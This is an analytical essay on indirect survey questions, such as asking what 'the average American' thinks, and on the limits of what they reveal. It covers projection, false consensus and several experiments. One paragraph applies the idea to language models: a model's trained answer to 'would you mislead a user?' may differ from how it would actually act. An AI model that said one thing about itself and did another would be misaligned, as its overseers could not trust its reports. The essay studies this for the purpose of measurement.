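# Indirect questions in human surveys and what they imply for language models' self-reports

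## How a question about other people is meant to reveal the respondent

Indirect questioning is a survey technique for subjects on which people tend to distort the truth about themselves. The researcher asks respondents what other people think or do, rather than asking about their own attitudes or behaviour, and treats the answers as information about the respondents. Market researchers have used the technique to study ethical shopping, and economists have used it to survey company managers about bribery. Respondents don't have to admit anything about themselves, but their answers may only reflect what they believe about other people.

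A very small change of wording can turn a direct question into an indirect one. In a 2007 telephone survey reported in *Consumer preferences for farm animal welfare* (Prickett, Norwood and Lusk, 2010), American households heard the statement that low meat prices are more important than the well-being of farm animals. A direct question asks whether the respondent agrees with this, while an indirect question asks whether the average American does. Some researchers change only the instruction above the list of statements. In the first experiment of *The Phantom of the ‘Responsible Consumer’* (2021), from the University of Kassel, about half of the participants judged a set of statements for themselves, while the rest judged the same set on behalf of a "typical German consumer".

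An indirect question's reference group is the people or firms it asks about. Common reference groups are average Americans, typical consumers, "most people", the respondent's friends or neighbours and, in business surveys, "firms like yours".

### Two ways of looking better than one is

Desirability bias is the shift of an answer toward what the respondent believes is socially approved. Robert Fisher's *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993), which tested indirect questions in three studies, attributes the bias to respondents' wish to avoid embarrassment and make a good impression on others. This explanation fits a shopper who knows she always buys the cheapest chicken but tells the interviewer otherwise, which psychologists call impression management. It does not quite fit a shopper who buys the cheapest chicken but sincerely believes she usually pays more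 for a better one. She has deceived herself, so she will give the same flattering answer even when nobody else can hear it.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus tested the distinction statistically in 1984, in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*. He gave undergraduates the common questionnaires for detecting people who describe themselves too favourably, then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. He found two main clusters, which he interpreted as self-deception and impression management. They fitted the answers better than an older division between claiming good traits and denying bad ones. He later built a questionnaire with a separate scale for each. The line between the two is less firm than their names suggest. *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* calls the two-part model well supported but cites studies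 that found other structures in some populations, and the Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* page describes a later version with four measures instead of two.

Researchers who use indirect questions often overlook that these questions may remove impression management without removing self-deception. A respondent has nothing to hide when the answer is no longer about her. But if the self-deceived shopper answers for "a typical consumer" by consulting her own habits, she will consult the habits she thinks she has, and her answer will contain the same flattering error. To learn the truth from her, a researcher needs a stronger psychological claim, that people see in others precisely what they cannot see in themselves. The history of the method begins with that claim.

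### From inkblots to the typical consumer

Sigmund Freud used the word projection for the process of placing one's own inner states in the outside world. According to *The Phantom of the ‘Responsible Consumer’*, he used it to explain paranoia, jealousy and the meaning of dreams. Psychoanalysts also treated it as a defence, in which a person who cannot bear a trait in himself finds it in somebody else. Clinical psychologists built tests on the idea, including the Rorschach test, in which the patient says what an inkblot looks like, and the Thematic Apperception Test, in which the patient makes up a story about a picture. *Consumer Research with Projective Techniques* (France, 2024) gives the common rationale that the image is too vague to have one clear interpretation, so the person has to fill in the details from his own needs and experience.

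In 1950 the American psychologist Mason Haire used a question about another person to study shoppers. Women who avoided instant coffee told interviewers that they disliked the flavour, but Haire suspected that this was not their real reason. He wrote two seven-item shopping lists, identical except that one included Nescafé instant coffee and the other Maxwell House ground coffee. Each respondent saw one list and described the character of the woman who had written it. Those who saw the Nescafé list tended to call her lazy, and few people would volunteer laziness as a reason for their own choice of coffee.

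Haire's study became a classic, but it already shows the problem with indirect questions. A respondent who calls the Nescafé buyer lazy may hold that opinion herself, may be repeating what she supposes other women think, or may be guessing what sort of household buys instant coffee. Her answer doesn't show which. Anderson (1978) questioned the method for a more mundane reason in *The Validity of Haire's Shopping List Projective Techniques*. The impression that a product made on respondents depended on the other items in the list. He concluded that the procedure may not be a valid way to learn what people associate with the users of a particular product.

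Consumer researchers later invented many techniques similar to the shopping list. They asked respondents to fill in a speech bubble in a cartoon of two shoppers, or to say which animal a brand resembled. The answers were vivid but hard to score, because somebody had to sort every story into categories. The samples were also often small. France adds that academic marketing researchers have mostly left such techniques to a few qualitative and practitioner journals. The clinical tests had a similar reputation, but France reports that later studies with standardised scoring found them satisfactorily reliable and valid when properly administered.

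The closed indirect question avoids the scoring problem because respondents tick a point on a scale, as they would in any survey. The only feature it keeps from the projective tradition is that it is about "a typical consumer" instead of "you".

A closed question about other people is much easier to analyse than an inkblot, but it is also much easier to answer without revealing anything about oneself. An inkblot has no correct reading, so people have little except themselves to draw on when they interpret it. Haire's shopper did not exist, so there was no correct description of her either. But what the average American thinks about meat prices is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish. Respondents can answer from what they know or believe they know, drawing on neighbours, news stories, supermarket shelves and prejudice.

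Indirect questions have survived partly because they are easy to use. In *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers*, Gregori, de Jong and Pieters rate questions about a respondent's social circle as very easy to design and mentally undemanding to answer, but as giving only moderate privacy. For stronger protection, researchers use other methods, including randomised response, which often serves as a benchmark for indirect questions. In this method, a coin or die whose result only the respondent sees determines whether he answers the sensitive question truthfully or gives a forced answer, for instance "yes" whenever the coin shows heads. Because the researcher knows the odds, she can estimate how many truthful "yes" answers the whole sample contains without knowing whether any particular "yes" is truthful.

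Indirect questions are also relevant to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train these models in how to talk about themselves. A model's reply to "would you mislead a user?" may therefore reflect that training more than what the model would do. Some models also shift their questionnaire answers toward socially approved ones, much as people do. Asking a model what AI assistants in general would do could get around the trained reply, but only if the answer depends on something about that particular model, and not just on the text about AI in its training data.

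### What goes into an answer

A simple formula separates the ingredients. Call the answer to an indirect question I, and write

I = wA + (1 − w)S + b

Here A is the respondent's true position, and S is what the respondent believes about the reference group from all other sources, such as observation, news or stereotype. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the respondent's own position influences the answer. The term b is any desirability bias that remains when the question is about other people.

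All quantities are on a scale from 0 to 100. A is 100 for a person who holds the position in question and 0 for a person who does not, so the average of A over a sample is the percentage who truly hold it. S and I can be estimates of the percentage of people in the group who hold the position or, where the survey allows only a yes or a no, the percentage chance of a yes.

The founders of the method hoped for w = 1 and b = 0. Then I = A, and the indirect question is a direct question without the bias. If w = 0, the answer is only a forecast about other people and would be the same whatever the respondent privately thought. b may not be zero if, for instance, the respondent doesn't want to sound cynical about his fellow citizens or notices what the question is for. This is more likely when the reference group closely resembles the respondent. A manager who says that firms like his pay bribes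 comes close to saying that his own firm does.

This formula is crude. It treats w as the same for everyone and assumes that the parts simply add together, and real answers must be messier. But it shows which quantities a researcher has to know or assume to infer anything about A from an indirect answer.

The weight w has two different sources. One is projection in the survey researcher's sense, where the respondent answers a question about others with her own attitude, so that "a typical consumer would buy this" is a report on herself. The other is false consensus, the tendency of people who hold a position to estimate that it is more common than people who don't hold it do. Here the respondent is trying to describe other people, and she uses her own position as part of the evidence.

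A little algebra shows why survey data do not separate the two. Let p be the part of the answer that is plain projection. The rest is an honest estimate, and in that estimate the respondent's own position has weight c and her other beliefs have weight 1 − c. With b set to zero,

I = pA + (1 − p)[cA + (1 − c)S]

Collecting the terms in A gives w = p + (1 − p)c. A weight of 0.3 can come from projection alone (p = 0.3, c = 0), from false consensus alone (p = 0, c = 0.3), or from a mixture of the two (such as p = 0.2, c = 0.125). If a researcher finds that people who put low prices first also give higher figures for "the average American", she can conclude that w is above zero, but she can't tell whether projection, false consensus or both caused it.

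*The Phantom of the 'Responsible Consumer'* treats the method's validity as a question of whether respondents predict what the reference group would say or project their own views onto it. False consensus falls between these, because the respondent does make a prediction but it still reveals her own view. A researcher who wants only to learn A doesn't need to know which of the two produces w. The two should respond differently to better information, though. Once she sees reliable figures on the group, a respondent who is honestly estimating has good reason to stop using her own case as evidence, while one who is indirectly describing herself has much less reason to change her answer.

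### Meat prices and the average American

In *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* (2009), the agricultural economists Jayson Lusk and Bailey Norwood report a survey of US households in which 15.6% of respondents said they thought low meat prices were more important than the well-being of farm animals, while 67.5% said the average American thinks so. Lusk and Norwood wrote that this result, together with earlier research on indirect questions, suggests that people care much less about farm animals than they say they do.

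The figures appear to come from the telephone survey that Prickett and colleagues describe. In July 2007 interviewers called 6,365 randomly selected phone numbers and obtained 1,019 usable responses, about 16% of the numbers and 37% of the people they reached. They described it only as a "food preference study" so that strong feelings about animals would not affect who took part. Women made up 65% of the sample, and 14% of them agreed with the price statement, compared with 24% of men, excluding neutral answers. Correcting the balance of the sexes would raise the direct figure by only a point or two, far too little to matter beside the 52-point gap.

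Other questions gave the same pattern. Faunalytics, a research group for animal advocates, summarises the survey in *Consumer Preferences For Farm Animal Welfare*. It reports that 95% of respondents said the care of farm animals was important to them, and 52% thought the average American shared the concern. It also notes that the Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation, paid for the survey, which was said to be independent.

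The economists' inference spread quickly. AgWired, a farm news site, listed among Norwood's conclusions that consumers generally do not care about farm animals as much as they say. Faunalytics' *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* says that a person's answer about other people is thought to reflect their own opinion more accurately than a direct answer does. Yet in the 2010 paper, Prickett and colleagues, who include both Lusk and Norwood, took direct answers to the same price statement more or less at face value and concluded that consumers want high standards of animal care even if food prices rise. This is hard to reconcile with the economists' inference, which treats the 15.6% from the direct question as mostly politeness rather than roughly the truth.

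To see what the gap can and cannot settle, write the direct answer as D = A + d, where d is the desirability bias in the direct question. In this case d is negative, because agreeing that cheap meat matters more than animals looks bad. Subtracting the direct answer from the indirect one gives

I − D = (1 − w)(S − A) + b − d

The size of the desirability bias is −d. The gap of 51.9 points equals it only if the other terms on the right-hand side sum to zero. That requires b to be zero and S to equal A on average, so what respondents believe about other Americans from outside sources must happen to be correct. (If w were exactly 1, S would drop out, but then respondents would be using no knowledge of other people at all.) If respondents think worse of their fellow citizens than the facts warrant, S is above A, and their low opinion of them adds to the gap as if it were their own hidden attitude.

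The survey did not measure w or S, so the following table gives the true share that would produce the 67.5% under several assumed values of each, with b = 0.

| Belief about Americans from other sources (S) | True share if w = 0.3 | True share if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85.0% | 72.5% |
| 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 59.2% |
| 90% | 15.0% | 52.5% |

In the last row, w is 0.3 and S is 90%, which gives a true share of 15%, almost exactly what respondents said about themselves. In that case, they would have been telling the truth, and the whole gap between the direct and indirect answers would come from their low opinion of other Americans. This remains possible up to a w of about 0.38. Above that, some desirability bias would have to be present, because an honest 15.6% could not produce an indirect answer of 67.5% even if every respondent's other sources pointed to "yes".

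An S of 90% is less extravagant than it sounds, because respondents were asked whether "the average American" holds a view, not what percentage of Americans hold it. A person may reasonably say yes if he thinks that slightly more than half of Americans hold the view. If the true share were 55% and every respondent knew it, all of them could still say that the average American puts low prices first, and the indirect figure would be 100%. The share of respondents who say yes can therefore be far from the percentages they have in mind.

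Ag Proud's *How do consumers perceive animal welfare*, a trade article about the survey, hinted at both explanations at the time. It warns that people give answers they feel are socially desirable and that survey respondents consider themselves morally above average. The first habit lowers the direct answer, and the second raises S, the belief about everybody else. Because both widen the gap, the gap alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

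Separate evidence does suggest that politeness plays some part. Lai, Boaitey and Minegishi used a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements in a list they agree with, not which ones. One random group's list also includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. The researchers found that direct questions consistently overstated public support on the farm-animal issues they examined. Their respondents opted in and were not a random sample of the public, and the result doesn't measure the bias in answers to Lusk and Norwood's statement. The finding makes it less likely that the 15.6% figure reflects honest answers, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is 67.5%.

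### Right about the group, right about the person

An invented example makes the sizes easier to grasp. Suppose that 40% of a population truly hold some unflattering view. Half of them deny it to interviewers, so the direct question returns 20%. People's stereotype of the population, from sources other than themselves, is that 70% hold the view. Let w be 0.3 and let b be zero, which is generous to the method, since it means that the indirect question has removed every trace of desirability bias. The average indirect answer is then

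0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 70 = 12 + 49 = 61

The direct question gives a figure 20 points too low and the indirect question gives one 21 points too high, so a researcher who trusts the indirect figure is wrong by about as much in the opposite direction. If she treats the gap between the two as desirability bias, she will estimate the bias at 41 points when it is really 20. She could not detect this mistake from the two percentages alone. The gap would look like a success, because the indirect question produced more admissions of the unflattering view, as the theory predicts.

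The 61% is a badly wrong estimate of how many people hold the view, but the individual answers behind it are still useful. Under the same assumptions, people who hold the view give an average indirect answer of 79, which is 0.3 × 100 plus 49, while those who do not hold it average 49. The 30-point difference comes entirely from w, and a researcher could use it to tell which respondents are more likely to hold the view.

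A survey question can have two separate kinds of accuracy. Group accuracy is how close the average answer comes to the group's true average. Individual accuracy is how well each respondent's answer tracks their own attitude or behaviour. The invented question has poor group accuracy and some individual accuracy, but different numbers would reverse this. If w is zero and everybody has read an accurate newspaper report that puts the figure at 40%, every respondent answers 40. The average is then exactly right, but nobody can tell from the answers who holds the view.

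That second case affects how to interpret the method's successes. Gregori and colleagues say indirect questions work because people tend to project their own behaviour onto others, and they cite the finding that questions about respondents' friends and neighbours improved polling for the 2016 US presidential election. Respondents may well have projected, but people also often know how their friends intend to vote, and voters who report what they know can make a forecast more accurate without projecting. In the formula, a well-informed S gives good group accuracy at any value of w.

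Indirect answers are also a less reliable guide to individuals than the difference between 79 and 49 suggests, because real respondents do not share one stereotype. Suppose w is still 0.3. One person holds the view and believes from other sources that 57% of people do, while another does not hold it but believes everyone else does, so S is 100%. Both give an indirect answer of 70. The more people's beliefs about the reference group differ, the less can be inferred from any one answer about the person who gave it. Averaging over many respondents evens out these differences where they are unrelated to people's own positions, but it does not correct an error in S that most respondents share.

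The two kinds of accuracy also require different checks. A researcher can check group accuracy against one trustworthy figure for the population, such as an election result or a market share. To check individual accuracy, she needs to know what each respondent actually thinks or did, which is what she was using the indirect question to find out.

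## Experiments that compare direct and indirect questions

Researchers seldom know what each respondent truly thinks, so most experiments on indirect questions compare group averages instead. They ask a randomly chosen half of the sample the direct question and the other half the indirect one. Random assignment makes the true attitudes in the two halves equal apart from chance, so a large difference in the averages must come from the wording. But the indirect wording removes a reason to look good and also brings in respondents' beliefs about other people. Experimenters have therefore looked for patterns that removing desirability bias would produce but beliefs about others would not.

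### Fisher's two tests

Robert Fisher tested two such patterns in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning*. One uses neutral items, questions where no answer looks better than another. For example, survey respondents would be embarrassed to say they would buy a running shoe made with child labour, but not to say that it looks comfortable. If indirect wording works by removing embarrassment, it should change the answers about buying but not the answers about comfort. Across several product categories and several indirect wordings, Fisher found that indirect questions reduced desirability bias on subjects open to social influence and had no significant effect on neutral ones.

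The neutral items are a useful control. People might, for instance, be less sure when they answer for a stranger and so avoid the ends of the scale. That would shift the answers about comfort as well as those about buying, and Fisher's result counts against this explanation.

A low opinion of other people is harder to exclude this way. On a neutral item there is no desirability bias in either answer, so the difference between the indirect answer I and the direct answer D reduces to

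I − D = (1 − w)(S − A)

where, as before, A is the respondent's true position, S the belief about the group from other sources, and w the weight on A. The difference is zero if w is 1, which is what Fisher hoped for. It is also zero at any other w, provided that people on average believe others to be like themselves on this point. Most people presumably do believe that a comfortable shoe feels comfortable to everyone. They can believe this and still think that everyone else is less scrupulous about child labour.

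To control properly for that low opinion, an experiment would need an item on which people think badly of others but have no wish to flatter themselves. Such items must be rare, because people mostly don't want to admit to the faults they look down on in others.

In the other test, Fisher varied which group the question asked about. Participants attributed an undesirable trait to a group they did not belong to, but not to their own group. Fisher took this as support for projection, because a person who wants to disown a trait can safely attribute it to outsiders, whereas attributing it to their own group would reflect on them.

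The result shows that respondents treat some questions about other people as safer than others, so a researcher who wants candour should be wary of reference groups that are too close to the respondent. It is weaker evidence for projection, because people could produce the same averages without consulting themselves. Suppose w is zero and people think 60% of the out-group and 25% of their own group have the trait. They will attribute it to the out-group and not to their own, and their answers will contain no information about which respondents have it. To find projection, a researcher would have to show that people who have the trait attribute it to the out-group more often than people who lack it.

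Interpreting the out-group result as projection raises another problem. If respondents use themselves as evidence about others, their own position should normally count for more when the others resemble them. Answers about the in-group would then reveal more about the respondents, unless embarrassment distorts those answers again. Fisher's pattern could mean that embarrassment returned when respondents were asked about the in-group, or that people think well of their own side, and the averages are the same in both cases.

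In *Toward a broader definition*, the market researcher DePaulo considers Fisher's most important finding to be that indirect answers predicted purchase intentions better than direct answers did. This is closer to a test of individual accuracy, since it compares respondents' answers with something else about them. But purchase intentions are also survey answers, and people can misstate them for the same reasons.

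Gregori and colleagues cite Fisher's study when they recommend indirect questions for cases where consumers are not consciously aware of their true behaviour, such as how often they snack. This recommendation goes beyond what Fisher's two tests show, because both concern the wish to look good and neither separates impression management from self-deception.

Fisher returned to the subject in 1998 with G. J. Tellis, in a paper subtitled *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* In the formula, an indirect question removes the bias d in the direct answer but adds an error of (1 − w)(S − A) + b, where b is the remaining desirability bias. The indirect question is worse when this new error is larger than d in absolute value. Neither of the 1993 tests measures the new error.

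### A shoe, a carbon footprint and a typical German

The two experiments in *The Phantom of the ‘Responsible Consumer’*, by Sven Kilian and Andreas Mann, repeat Fisher's neutral-item test and add two checks. The first experiment had 306 participants from a university subject pool, with an average age of 25. They saw an Amazon-style page for a product with a fictitious rating that indicated a high carbon footprint. Participants placed the product at 2.15 on a seven-point scale of environmental quality, so the rating worked as intended. Then 156 participants answered for themselves and 150 answered for a "typical German consumer".

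*The Phantom of the ‘Responsible Consumer’* reports the following averages, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| What the statements measured | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the environmental problem | 5.60 | 4.38 |
| Feeling accountable for it | 5.51 | 4.09 |
| Feeling morally obliged not to buy | 4.96 | 3.91 |
| Intention to buy | 3.13 | 5.01 |
| Intention to recommend the product | 1.71 | 3.16 |
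| Belief that it is stable and comfortable (neutral) | 4.49 | 4.71 |
| Importance of stability and comfort (neutral) | 6.11 | 5.96 |

The gap in buying intention was 1.88 points, or 1.32 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of a few words. On average, participants called it rather unlikely that they would buy the product but rather likely that a typical German would. The differences on the neutral items were small and not statistically significant.

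Kilian and Mann concluded that desirability bias drives the differences, but their sample may offer another explanation. They note that the participants were younger and better educated than the general public and may have been particularly sensitive to sustainability. If so, the participants may in fact have been less willing than a typical German to buy the product, and may have known it. The neutral items would not reveal this, because a young graduate has no special reason to think that older shoppers care less about comfort.

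The results could fit honest direct answers without participants holding any extreme belief. Suppose that every direct answer was honest and that w was 0.3. For the indirect average to be 5.01, the participants' other beliefs about the typical German would have to average about 5.8 out of 7. They would have to think that most Germans who want the product buy it whatever its carbon rating. That belief may be wrong, but it is an ordinary one for an environmentally minded person.

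### Did the participants describe themselves?

Kilian and Mann knew that participants might merely be predicting what other consumers would say, so they designed a check. After the main questions, everyone answered two direct questions about the expectations of people close to them. For instance, participants rated how far they agreed that the people who mattered to them wanted them to consider a product's carbon footprint. Psychological theories of moral behaviour predict that these expectations, called subjective norms, correlate with a person's own feelings of obligation, but not that one person's family and friends affect the conscience of a typical German. Kilian and Mann reasoned that if the norms correlate with the indirect answers as strongly as with the direct ones, participants must have been describing themselves.

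The correlation between norms and moral obligation was 0.33 in the direct group and 0.25 in the indirect group. The correlations between norms and buying intention were 0.19 and 0.17 in absolute value. All four differed significantly from zero, but the differences between the two groups were not significant. Kilian and Mann took this as support for projection, and they again found no significant difference between the groups in their second experiment.

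The weak point is the step from the typical German to the participant's picture of him. A participant's friends can influence that picture without influencing the typical German himself. Imagine a woman whose friends often talk about carbon footprints. Asked how guilty a typical German would feel, she thinks of the people she knows and guesses fairly guilty. A man whose friends never mention the subject guesses lower. Neither bases the guess on how guilty they would feel themselves. Across many such participants, the guesses will still rise with their friends' norms, so the researcher will find a correlation even though w is zero.

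The formula makes the assumption visible. Write N for a participant's subjective norms and cov for covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If leftover desirability bias is unrelated to the norms, then

cov(I, N) = w cov(A, N) + (1 − w) cov(S, N)

Kilian and Mann's argument requires cov(S, N) to be zero, so that any correlation between the norms and the indirect answers comes through the participant's own position A. But S consists of what people have learned about others, much of it from the people around them. Even a weak influence could produce a correlation of 0.25, since that means the norms account for only about 6% of the variation in the indirect answers.

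If this assumption were true, the data would give a rough estimate of w. The slope of buying intention on the norms should be multiplied by w when the question becomes indirect. Each slope is proportional to the correlation times the spread of the answers, which is 0.19 × 1.51 = 0.29 for the direct group and 0.17 × 1.32 = 0.22 for the indirect group, so w would be nearly 0.8. This estimate also assumes that people with greener friends do not flatter themselves more than others in the direct answers. With w that high, the direct answers could not have been honest, because if they were, beliefs about the typical German would have to average almost 12 on a scale that ends at 7. Without the first assumption, w could be anything down to zero, and the direct answers could have been perfectly truthful.

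The experiment was also too small to show that two weak correlations are equal. With groups of 156 and 150 people, even an indirect correlation of zero would only just have differed significantly from the direct correlation of 0.19, and only on a one-sided test. In the second experiment, with 84 people in the direct group and 80 in the indirect group, a drop in correlation of less than about 0.25 would usually have gone undetected. The failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence by itself. The better evidence is that the indirect correlations were above zero, but honest forecasts based on the people respondents know would explain that as well as projection does.

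Kilian and Mann examined one rival explanation, that participants with moderate green values might have imagined a typical German much like themselves. This would produce a correlation only among those participants. The correlations did not vary systematically with green values, which argues against this explanation. However, participants may still have generalised from their friends, which people at every level of green values can do.

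They had the data for a more direct test, since participants had described their own green consumption values in a questionnaire at least 48 hours before the experiment. The test would be whether people with greener values gave greener answers for the typical German, after allowing for the norms of their friends and family. A clear relationship would be good evidence that w is above zero. However, it would not distinguish projection from false consensus, and the green values were themselves measured with direct questions.

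### The comparison with randomised response

For the second experiment, Kilian and Mann recruited 334 people through a German platform for paid online tasks and analysed the answers of 321. The product was a running shoe from an invented brand, and participants read a mock UNICEF article about child labour and bad working conditions in the brand's factories. One group answered for themselves and another for "a typical consumer". A third group, added as an outside standard, answered for themselves under randomised response. Before each statement they rolled a digital die. On a 1, 2, 3 or 4 they gave their true answer, and on a 5 or 6 they rolled again and ticked a number determined by the die.

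If randomised response gives people enough privacy to be truthful, its average is an estimate of the truth, and the other two averages can be compared with it. This is a much stronger check than the neutral items, because it applies to the sensitive statements themselves. *The Phantom of the ‘Responsible Consumer’* gives these results:

| Statement | Direct | Randomised response | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
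| I am personally responsible for the injustices if I buy | 5.30 | 4.71 | 4.60 |
| I would have a guilty conscience | 5.43 | 4.75 | 4.64 |
| I would buy the product | 2.50 | 3.33 | 3.88 |
| I would recommend it | 1.86 | 2.55 | 2.88 |

On all four statements, the direct answers were significantly more flattering than the answers under randomised response. This is good evidence of desirability bias in this sample, and it does not depend on beliefs about typical consumers. The indirect averages did not differ significantly from those under randomised response. If we treat the randomised answers as true, the direct question understated buying intention by 0.83 points and the indirect question overstated it by 0.55. On responsibility and guilt, the indirect question was only 0.11 points off. By this standard, the indirect question was more accurate than the direct one on every sensitive statement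 that showed a gap.

It is less certain that the indirect answers were accurate. The difference in buying intention between the indirect and randomised groups had a p-value of 0.090 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. There were three comparisons, so the uncorrected value was about 0.03. The correction makes it harder to claim a difference, which made it easier for Kilian and Mann to claim, as they wanted to, that there was none. The data are compatible with the indirect answers overstating buying intention by anything from almost nothing to about a full point.

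The indirect answers were also less flattering than the randomised-response answers on all four statements. We would expect this if participants thought typical consumers were somewhat worse than they themselves really were. If w is 0.3 and there is no leftover bias, a 0.55-point overstatement of buying intention means that participants, going by their other beliefs alone, would rate the typical consumer about 0.8 points above their own true average.

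The randomised answers may also have been too flattering, though, in which case the indirect answers were closer to the truth than they appear. The method protects respondents only if nobody else sees the die, and a website can record the roll of a digital die. Subtracting the direct and indirect groups from the 321 participants leaves 157 in the randomised group, but the analysis used only 75 to 98 of their answers to each statement. This suggests that the researchers identified the forced answers and dropped them. A participant who suspected this had little more privacy than somebody answering a direct question.

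Contrary to expectation, the question format barely affected answers about whether buying products made under poor working conditions prevents improvements for the workers. The averages were 5.58 for direct questions, 5.50 for indirect ones and 5.67 under randomised response. In the first experiment, awareness of the problem had been more than a point lower when the question was indirect. Kilian and Mann suspect that the vivid article about child labour made the problem so salient that it offset any desirability bias. They may be right, but the result also fits if participants were predicting a typical consumer's views. Having just read the article, they may have assumed that a typical consumer who had read it too would come to the same view of the facts but still buy the shoe.

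### When one person answers both questions

In the experiments described so far, each participant answered either for themselves or for others. If the same person does both, a researcher can see how that person's two answers relate. In *Applying the Direct and Indirect Methods of Purchase Intentions to Assess Interest*, McManus and Roszkowski (2013) surveyed 343 people about a proposed graduate student association. Respondents rated how likely they were to take part in its academic, social, advocacy and community service functions, and how likely "other graduate students" were to do so.

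The two ratings correlated at between 0.47 and 0.51 for all four functions, as projection would predict. On average, people rated their own interest above others' only for the academic function, where their own stated interest was highest. This does not fit the usual account that people overstate their interest in worthy activities, which would predict the same gap for community service, surely the most virtuous of the four.

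McManus and Roszkowski found that respondents with a strong interest rated others as less interested than themselves, while respondents with little interest rated others as more interested. They suggest that people start from their own rating and adjust it toward a middle value. The formula gives the same pattern without any desirability bias. If w is 0.5 and everyone's outside belief about graduate students is 3 on a five-point scale, a respondent at 5 will give 4 for the others, and a respondent at 1 will give 2. The average gap between self and others then depends on whether the sample is more or less interested than people suppose graduate students to be, so it can be positive or negative.

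A gap between direct and indirect answers may reflect a general pull toward the middle of the scale rather than bias, and some of Kilian and Mann's results fit that explanation. When the question became indirect, their participants' high scores for problem awareness and accountability fell, and the very low score for recommending the product rose. But a pull toward the middle cannot explain why buying intention moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, or why the importance of comfort stayed close to 6.

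Asking the same person both questions may also account for part of the correlations of about 0.5. A respondent who has just rated herself has that number in mind when she rates others, and may use it as a starting point only because it is there.

Research on student drinking gives better support to the idea that desirability bias contributes to the gap. Students commonly believe that the average student drinks more than they do. *Self-other Differences in Student Drinking Norms Research* (2016) asked some students about both themselves and others, and measured each student's tendency to give socially desirable answers. Students with a stronger tendency reported a larger difference between themselves and the average student, even after the study controlled for demographics and weekly drinking. If the gap came only from accurate self-reports and a shared stereotype, it should not depend on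 this tendency. But students who sincerely believe they are better than others would also tend to score high on such a measure, so part of the connection may come from their view of others and not from false reports about themselves.

### Bias that survives the change of wording

Indirect questions may not remove all desirability bias, even if they remove some. *The importance and efficacy of controlling for social desirability response bias* examined this with a main sample of 365 business majors, who answered ethics questions in the first person and in the third person. The students also completed Delroy Paulhus's impression management scale, which counts how many of 20 statements a person answers in an improbably virtuous way.

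Students with higher scores showed a larger difference between their first-person and third-person answers. The researchers call this difference the halo effect, and they take its correlation with the score as a sign that indirect questions control the bias better than direct ones. But the score remained a significant predictor even when the questions were indirect and students filled in the questionnaire without an interviewer. Leaving the score out of the analysis changed which other variables were significant. The researchers concluded that indirect wording is insufficient and that studies should also measure the bias directly, which fewer than 5% of survey studies on accounting and ethics do.

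In the formula, they conclude that b is not zero. A student who wants to look good may avoid saying that most people would falsify an invoice, since it sounds cynical or shows that the thought came easily to him. This is plausible, but an almost opposite explanation also fits the result. Some people score high on the scale because they really are unusually scrupulous. If they also use themselves as evidence about others, they will expect more honesty from other people, and their scores will predict their indirect answers even if no bias is left. The paper mentions studies outside business in which controlling for such scores made the results less valid. So when scores significantly predict indirect answers, the method could have failed to remove the bias, or it could have succeeded in picking up the respondent's own position.

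### Two wordings, two scales

All the comparisons above assume that a score means the same thing under both wordings. Harel, Seaman and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in a randomised experiment with 8,426 young people in Kenya and Pakistan, by far the largest of these studies. They looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same underlying attitude, but in different groups, have different chances of agreeing with a questionnaire item. Here, one group received direct questions and the other received indirect ones. They found that the wording changed how the scales should be scored, and they advise caution in replacing direct questions with indirect ones.

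Suppose a prejudice scale contains the statement "I would refuse to sit next to a member of that group." Few people admit to this, so anyone who agrees is probably very prejudiced, and the answer should count heavily in the score. If the question is instead whether "most people" would refuse, and nearly everyone says yes, agreement no longer distinguishes respondents and should count for very little. A researcher who scores both wordings the same way will therefore get totals that cannot be compared.

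One way the formula from the previous section is too simple is that it uses a single w for the whole survey. Some statements may lead respondents to think of themselves, while others may bring to mind an opinion they already hold about the public. If so, the indirect version of a scale mixes self-description and stereotype in proportions that vary by statement.

There are hints of the same problem in *The Phantom of the 'Responsible Consumer'*. Cronbach's alpha is a measure, usually between 0 and 1, of how closely the answers to related statements agree. For the two statements about problem awareness in the first experiment, alpha was 0.58 when participants answered for themselves and 0.78 when they answered for a typical German. It also rose for accountability, from 0.75 to 0.89, and for the neutral items, but did not change for moral obligation or buying intention. Perhaps people hold mixed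 views about their own responsibility but answer for a typical German from one general impression. Indirect wording also changed the answers about the importance of comfort, a neutral item, in a way that a comparison of averages cannot detect. The averages were nearly the same, but answers varied more from person to person, with a standard deviation of 1.00 under indirect wording and 0.60 under direct wording.

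## False consensus: one's own position as evidence about others

In 1931 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport reported that the more students admitted to cheating in an exam, the more cheating they expected of other students. Indirect questions depend on this kind of link between people's own conduct and their guesses about others. But these students had already admitted what they did, so the link came from something other than a wish to conceal it.

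### The sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the link in *The “False Consensus Effect”* and tested it in four studies at Stanford University. In the best-known study, an experimenter asked 80 undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the rest. Students could refuse without losing their course credit. Each student privately ticked a box to accept or refuse, then estimated what percentage of students would accept.

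| Board | Accepted | Average estimate by those who accepted | Average estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 28 of 40 | 60.8% | 43.3% |
| Repent | 20 of 40 | 63.5% | 23.3% |
| Both | 48 of 80 | 62.2% | 33.0% |

Sixty percent of the students accepted. Those who accepted estimated this share almost correctly, while those who refused guessed 27 points too low. The 80 estimates averaged about 50%, some 10 points too low, but they still helped to distinguish the students who accepted from those who refused. The students believed the choice was real.

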